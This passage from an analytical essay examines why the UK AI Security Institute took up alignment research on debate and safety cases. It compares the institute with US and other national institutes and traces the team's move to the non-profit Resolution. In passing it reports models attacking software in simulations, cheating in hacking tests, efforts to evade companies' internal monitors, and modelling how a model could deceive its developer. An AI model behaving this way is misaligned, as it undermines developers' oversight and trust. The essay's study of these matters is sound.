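The request covered new models, and the institute kept studying models it could already use. It published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in September. The Mythos 5 investigation came out 12 days after the reported reversal and drew on more than 5,000 simulated runs, so the institute had probably started much of the work before the reversal. By then it had also run Mythos 5.1 hundreds of times with its full chain of thought, so Anthropic had provided access to that model, though perhaps only after the White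 House reversed its position.

The powers the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted would help against a company that simply preferred not to cooperate, but they might not have prevented the interruption. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a group of American organisations, so a rule for companies selling models in Britain might not have covered it. Even a broader rule would have left Anthropic with conflicting demands from two governments.

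### How much alignment research relies on access

Most alignment projects take months, so the interruption was too short to be a good test of how much the research relies on access. A more useful question is what would have happened if the White House had not relented.

Without access to AI companies, the institute's research on debate would have continued much as before. Proving a theorem about a prover and an estimator doesn't require an unreleased model, and the institute can pay outside mathematicians whether or not Anthropic cooperates. Its researchers could also have kept writing safety case sketches, although they would have had to guess more about how companies work. They could have run experiments on public models, but might have missed behaviour that appears only in stronger ones.

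Without access to the newest models, research on how they behave would have fallen behind quickly. The institute would have known that Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of runs, but not that its successor, Mythos 5.1, almost never did. It would also have had no evidence of its own with which to question Anthropic's explanation for the improvement. Safety cases would have suffered too, because someone outside the company has to be able to check its evidence that a model is aligned.

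Access therefore explains some of the institute's alignment research much better than the rest. The Mythos 5 investigation and the earlier sabotage tests depended on developers' cooperation, while the debate theorems and the debate safety-case sketch did not. None of the Mythos 5 investigation's six authors had co-written the debate sketch.

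## Comparison with other institutes and with the period after Irving left

Each of the three explanations for the institute's alignment research implies something about other countries' institutes and about what should have happened at AISI after Irving left. So does a fourth explanation, that the whole field was turning to safety cases in 2024 and the institute followed.

| If this mattered most | Other institutes should | After Irving left, AISI should |
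|---|---|---|
| The mandate | Do similar research if their remits are similar | Carry on, because its remit stayed the same |
| The recruits | Work on what their senior researchers worked on before | Lose the subjects that the departing researchers brought |
| Access to companies | Have alignment teams if their access is as good | Carry on while it keeps its access |
| The trend in the field | Take up safety cases at about the same time | Carry on while the field stays interested |

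There are few institutes to compare, and they differ from AISI in several ways at once, so none of these tests is clean.

### The US institute

The closest comparison is with the United States, whose institute also hired one of the inventors of debate. The White House announced the US AI Safety Institute in the autumn of 2023, about when Britain founded its own. It was legally part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, Congress had appropriated no money for it by November 2023, and NIST had only about 20 employees working on emerging technologies and responsible AI. The UK institute had taken on 23 technical researchers by February 2024. Congress provided up to $10 million for the US institute in its spending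 act of March 2024.

The US institute's stated aims were also narrower. It was meant to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test for new risks. Its aims included no promise like Britain's to fund neglected research.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate paper with Irving and founded the Alignment Research Center, became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024. If researchers' past work determined what their institutes studied, the US institute should have had an alignment programme at least as strong as AISI's.

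The U.S. institute apparently never had an alignment theory team. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that Christiano would design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for "capabilities of national security concern", and advise on reducing the risks. His NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, lists the same duties. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, described his government work similarly when it appointed him to its board.

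Irving chose his own topics when he entered government, while Christiano's department announced his duties along with his appointment. Irving could also return to technical research, and his institute could pay other people to help. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that people in government who get results with this kind of freedom tend to be given more of it. Christiano's institute had a much smaller budget. His case suggests that a researcher's history has little effect on an institute's agenda unless the researcher also gets enough money and the freedom to choose problems.

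It is also possible that Christiano preferred to work on testing. He had started the group that became METR, and the Alignment Research Center could continue its theoretical work without him. He was running the center by November 2026, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). But a preference for testing would also be a problem for the recruits explanation, because it would mean that someone with a long record in alignment theory can join a government institute and stop working on the subject.

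The American case is even stronger evidence that access to models doesn't lead to alignment research on its own. The US institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, as Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported when its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Blog* lists two joint tests from late 2024, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Both institutes tested the same models before release, and within six months AISI had published an alignment research agenda.

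The comparison fits the mandate explanation, since the US institute was set up to write standards and run tests, and did roughly that. But later interest from the White House doesn't seem to have changed the institute's work. In July 2025, a week before the Alignment Project opened, the White House called for similar funding, as Transformer noted. The project's website lists no US government body among the backers. A year later, the US institute was still testing models with AISI, and the two published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking abilities.

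The US institute has since become much less stable. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July 2026 its director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described it as "tiny", without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

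Christiano's role shrank over the same period. He was still a senior technical adviser at the US institute when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he withdrew from all model evaluations and from anything involving OpenAI. The president and the institute's directors had changed too, so his smaller role is not a good explanation for the institute's troubles.

### Canada, Australia and Singapore

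Canada has supported alignment research mainly by helping to fund it. Its AI safety institute and CIFAR, the research organisation that handles the Canadian grants, were among the first backers of the Alignment Project. In the UK government announcement, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the partners wanted AI systems that were "not only powerful, but reliable". British ministers had spoken in similarly general terms in 2023.

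The Canadian institute could do this without its own specialist in debate, because AISI's team had already divided the subject into problems for outsiders to work on. Canada gives the mandate explanation some support, because a government with only general aims did end up paying for alignment research. But it joined a fund that Irving's team had designed, and there is no way to know whether it would have started one itself. The same is true of Australia, whose institute joined later. AISI and the Australian institute signed a separate agreement in May 2026 on sharing research and good practice in testing.

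Singapore is a better test of whether worrying about loss of control leads a government to alignment research. Its Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, announced in 2023, brings companies, academics and non-profits together to test AI systems. The paper describing it stressed the need to test for extreme risks, including deception and autonomous replication, in which a system makes working copies of itself. In Singapore these worries led to a testing programme, which is the most direct response to them. Britain's 2023 policy paper listed similar worries, but it also promised research beyond testing, and that promise gave Irving's team the opportunity to do such research.

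Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that ten other countries now have a body like AISI, often set up with British help. Their joint work is mostly testing. They meet as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which gathered in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good practice in evaluation. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving how many such institutes the world needs, he said that more would probably be good. He advises new institutes to do some research to build their technical skills, but not to test for almost every risk as AISI does. He would rather governments pooled their evidence, and he didn't suggest that each institute needs an alignment team.

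### Where the alignment team went

Irving announced in May 2026 that he would leave AISI, while staying on as an adviser. He left because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. He called AISI his favourite job so far and encouraged other senior researchers to apply for his post. This makes his departure a fairly good test of his influence. If he had left because the institute was losing interest in alignment, that loss of interest could explain any later decline in the work.

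Several of his colleagues left to join him, so their departures are a less clear test. They and researchers from Timaeus, an organisation that works on alignment theory, founded a non-profit called Sequent. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch that June, and the founders later renamed the non-profit Resolution. The founding team includes Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate safety-case sketch, and Alex Holness-Tofts, who ran operations for the Alignment Project. More researchers from AISI's alignment team joined them. Marie Buhl and Benjamin Hilton, the sketch's other two authors, are not among the named founders.

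Resolution plans to continue AISI's work on debate and other kinds of scalable oversight, complexity theory, and asymptotic guarantees, which it defines much as AISI's alignment team did. It also wants to fill one of the largest gaps in the debate sketch. A proof that debate has a safe equilibrium is useless if ordinary training never reaches that equilibrium. The founders hope that Timaeus's work on how neural networks learn will show which equilibria training can reach.

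They also expect the two groups' methods to complement each other during training. Timaeus's theory might show when a developer can best influence a model's behaviour, but not what the behaviour should be. Scalable oversight could supply the judgement about what to reward. The founders write that AISI's alignment team and Timaeus had already worked together, and that this was one of their reasons for joining forces.

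Resolution differs from the AISI team mainly in how it plans to do the work. Irving described the AISI team as a bet on field building, which meant getting more people to work on alignment. Resolution will spend more on AI systems that do the research. Irving thinks theory suits this approach because a proof is either right or wrong, so a computer can check much of the work. Choosing which theorems are worth proving is harder to automate, and the founders are not confident that the approach will work in time. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, on what could go wrong.

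Resolution has much more money for this than the alignment team had. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (formerly Open Philanthropy), its founders report a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing they need. The full grant is worth roughly £120 million, more than four times the first round of the Alignment Project.

The founders gave up the institute's access to unreleased models when they left. They expect companies may want strong security before sharing such models with a non-profit, and a company may not be free to share them if someone else decides who gets access. They also considered joining an AI company, which would have solved the access problem. They decided against it partly because they want to be able to speak out if alignment proves too hard, and because they think company research has narrowed to a few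 mostly experimental approaches. Their choice suggests they don't think debate theory depends on privileged access.

### What the institute did next

AISI does not appear to have replaced Irving directly. In November 2026 its *About* page listed no chief scientist. It named two research directors, Chris Summerfield and Pawan Mudigonda. Summerfield leads the research on AI's effects on people. Mudigonda used to work at Google DeepMind and was part of the team behind AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to invent and improve algorithms. The institute was also inviting people to express interest in a research director post.

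The Alignment Project also stalled, and the second round planned for summer 2026 did not take place. An obvious possible reason is that Irving and Holness-Tofts left, since the fund needed people who could judge proposals and advise grant holders. Existing grant holders can still discuss ideas with an expert from UK AISI's alignment team, although fewer people are left to do this. Resolution also plans to fund some outside researchers, so part of the team's funding role may have moved there with the staff who left.

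The institute's publications are harder to interpret. Its blog listed nothing on debate or alignment theory between Irving's announcement and late October 2026, but it had hardly covered the subject while he was there. The alignment team published its theoretical work mainly as papers and forum posts, so the lack of blog posts is weak evidence that the work has ended.

The blog does show that research on how models behave continued. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, and described its attempts to get past the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The investigation of Mythos 5 followed in October. This work began before Irving left and relies on developers' models more than on any one researcher's ideas.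 The July incident also gave the institute a pressing reason to do more of it.

Recruitment suggests a similar shift. The UK AI Security Institute's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* page had eight entries in October 2026. Only one was listed under alignment, for someone to lead the team that models how AI agents could cause harm. An earlier advertisement from the institute, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, gives examples of the work. A researcher might describe step by step how a model could deceive its developer while working inside the company, judge how plausible each step is, and turn the result into instructions for the institute's testers. Another of the eight entries was for an "Alignment Red Team", which belongs to the testing side of the institute, and neither job title suggests work on debate.

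The institute had started recruiting for the risk-modelling team while Irving was still there, so at least part of the move towards practical risks began before he left. A single month's vacancies are also weak evidence, because a team that has lost several theorists might be waiting for a new research director before it hires more.

Several other things changed at AISI in the same year. Adam Beaumont was its director in December 2025, but Henry de Zoete was director by the following autumn. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July, shortly before it dealt with the incident in its own tests. Any of these changes could have drawn attention away from theory, but they don't explain why debate, asymptotic guarantees and a plan to fund outside researchers all appeared at Irving's new organisation within months, which is what one would expect if the people mattered most.

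The mandate explanation does worse on this test, though it could still be right. Ministers had not told the institute to drop alignment, and its website still lists alignment as a research area, describing it as the question of how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to improve this. The institute has plenty of people who can test how reliable a system is, but improving reliability takes researchers who know how to train a safer system, and AISI has lost several of them.

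### Whether the institute followed a trend

Interest in safety cases was spreading in 2024 independently of AISI. Clymer and colleagues published their proposal in March, before Irving started. At the Seoul summit in May, companies made commitments about managing dangerous capabilities, which gave them a reason to ask what evidence would be good enough. By August, two AI companies had put safety cases in their plans. The institute's three blog posts labelled "Safety Cases" appeared between August 2024 and February 2025, so on this timeline it joined an existing trend.

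AISI also helped to spread the trend. In September 2024 it invited AI companies and researchers to a conference on frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' written policies for handling dangerous capabilities. By the end of the year, researchers elsewhere were citing Irving's plan. AISI had therefore created some of the interest around it, and using that interest to explain the institute's own choices would be circular.

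The shared trend seems to have made safety cases an easy choice for AISI, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because other government institutes could ignore it. The US institute was well placed to follow the trend, since it worked closely with AISI, tested the same companies' models and employed a well-known alignment researcher. But there is little sign that it wrote safety cases of its own.

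The trend explains the work on debate much less well. Irving told 80,000 Hours that "the labs just aren't doing any theory hardly at all", and he thought this was because experiments had worked well for them. He was exaggerating slightly, because Google DeepMind had supported his own theoretical work on debate and has since run experiments on it. But a government institute copying the leading companies in 2024 would have studied how models behave or how to monitor them, rather than setting up a team to look for proofs.

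Alignment theory received large sums only after AISI had published its alignment agenda and opened its fund. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the 2026 grant to Resolution as its largest ever for AI safety. Most of the foundation's grants of over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks also date from that year. By then Irving's team had spent a year dividing alignment into research problems and looking for people to solve them.
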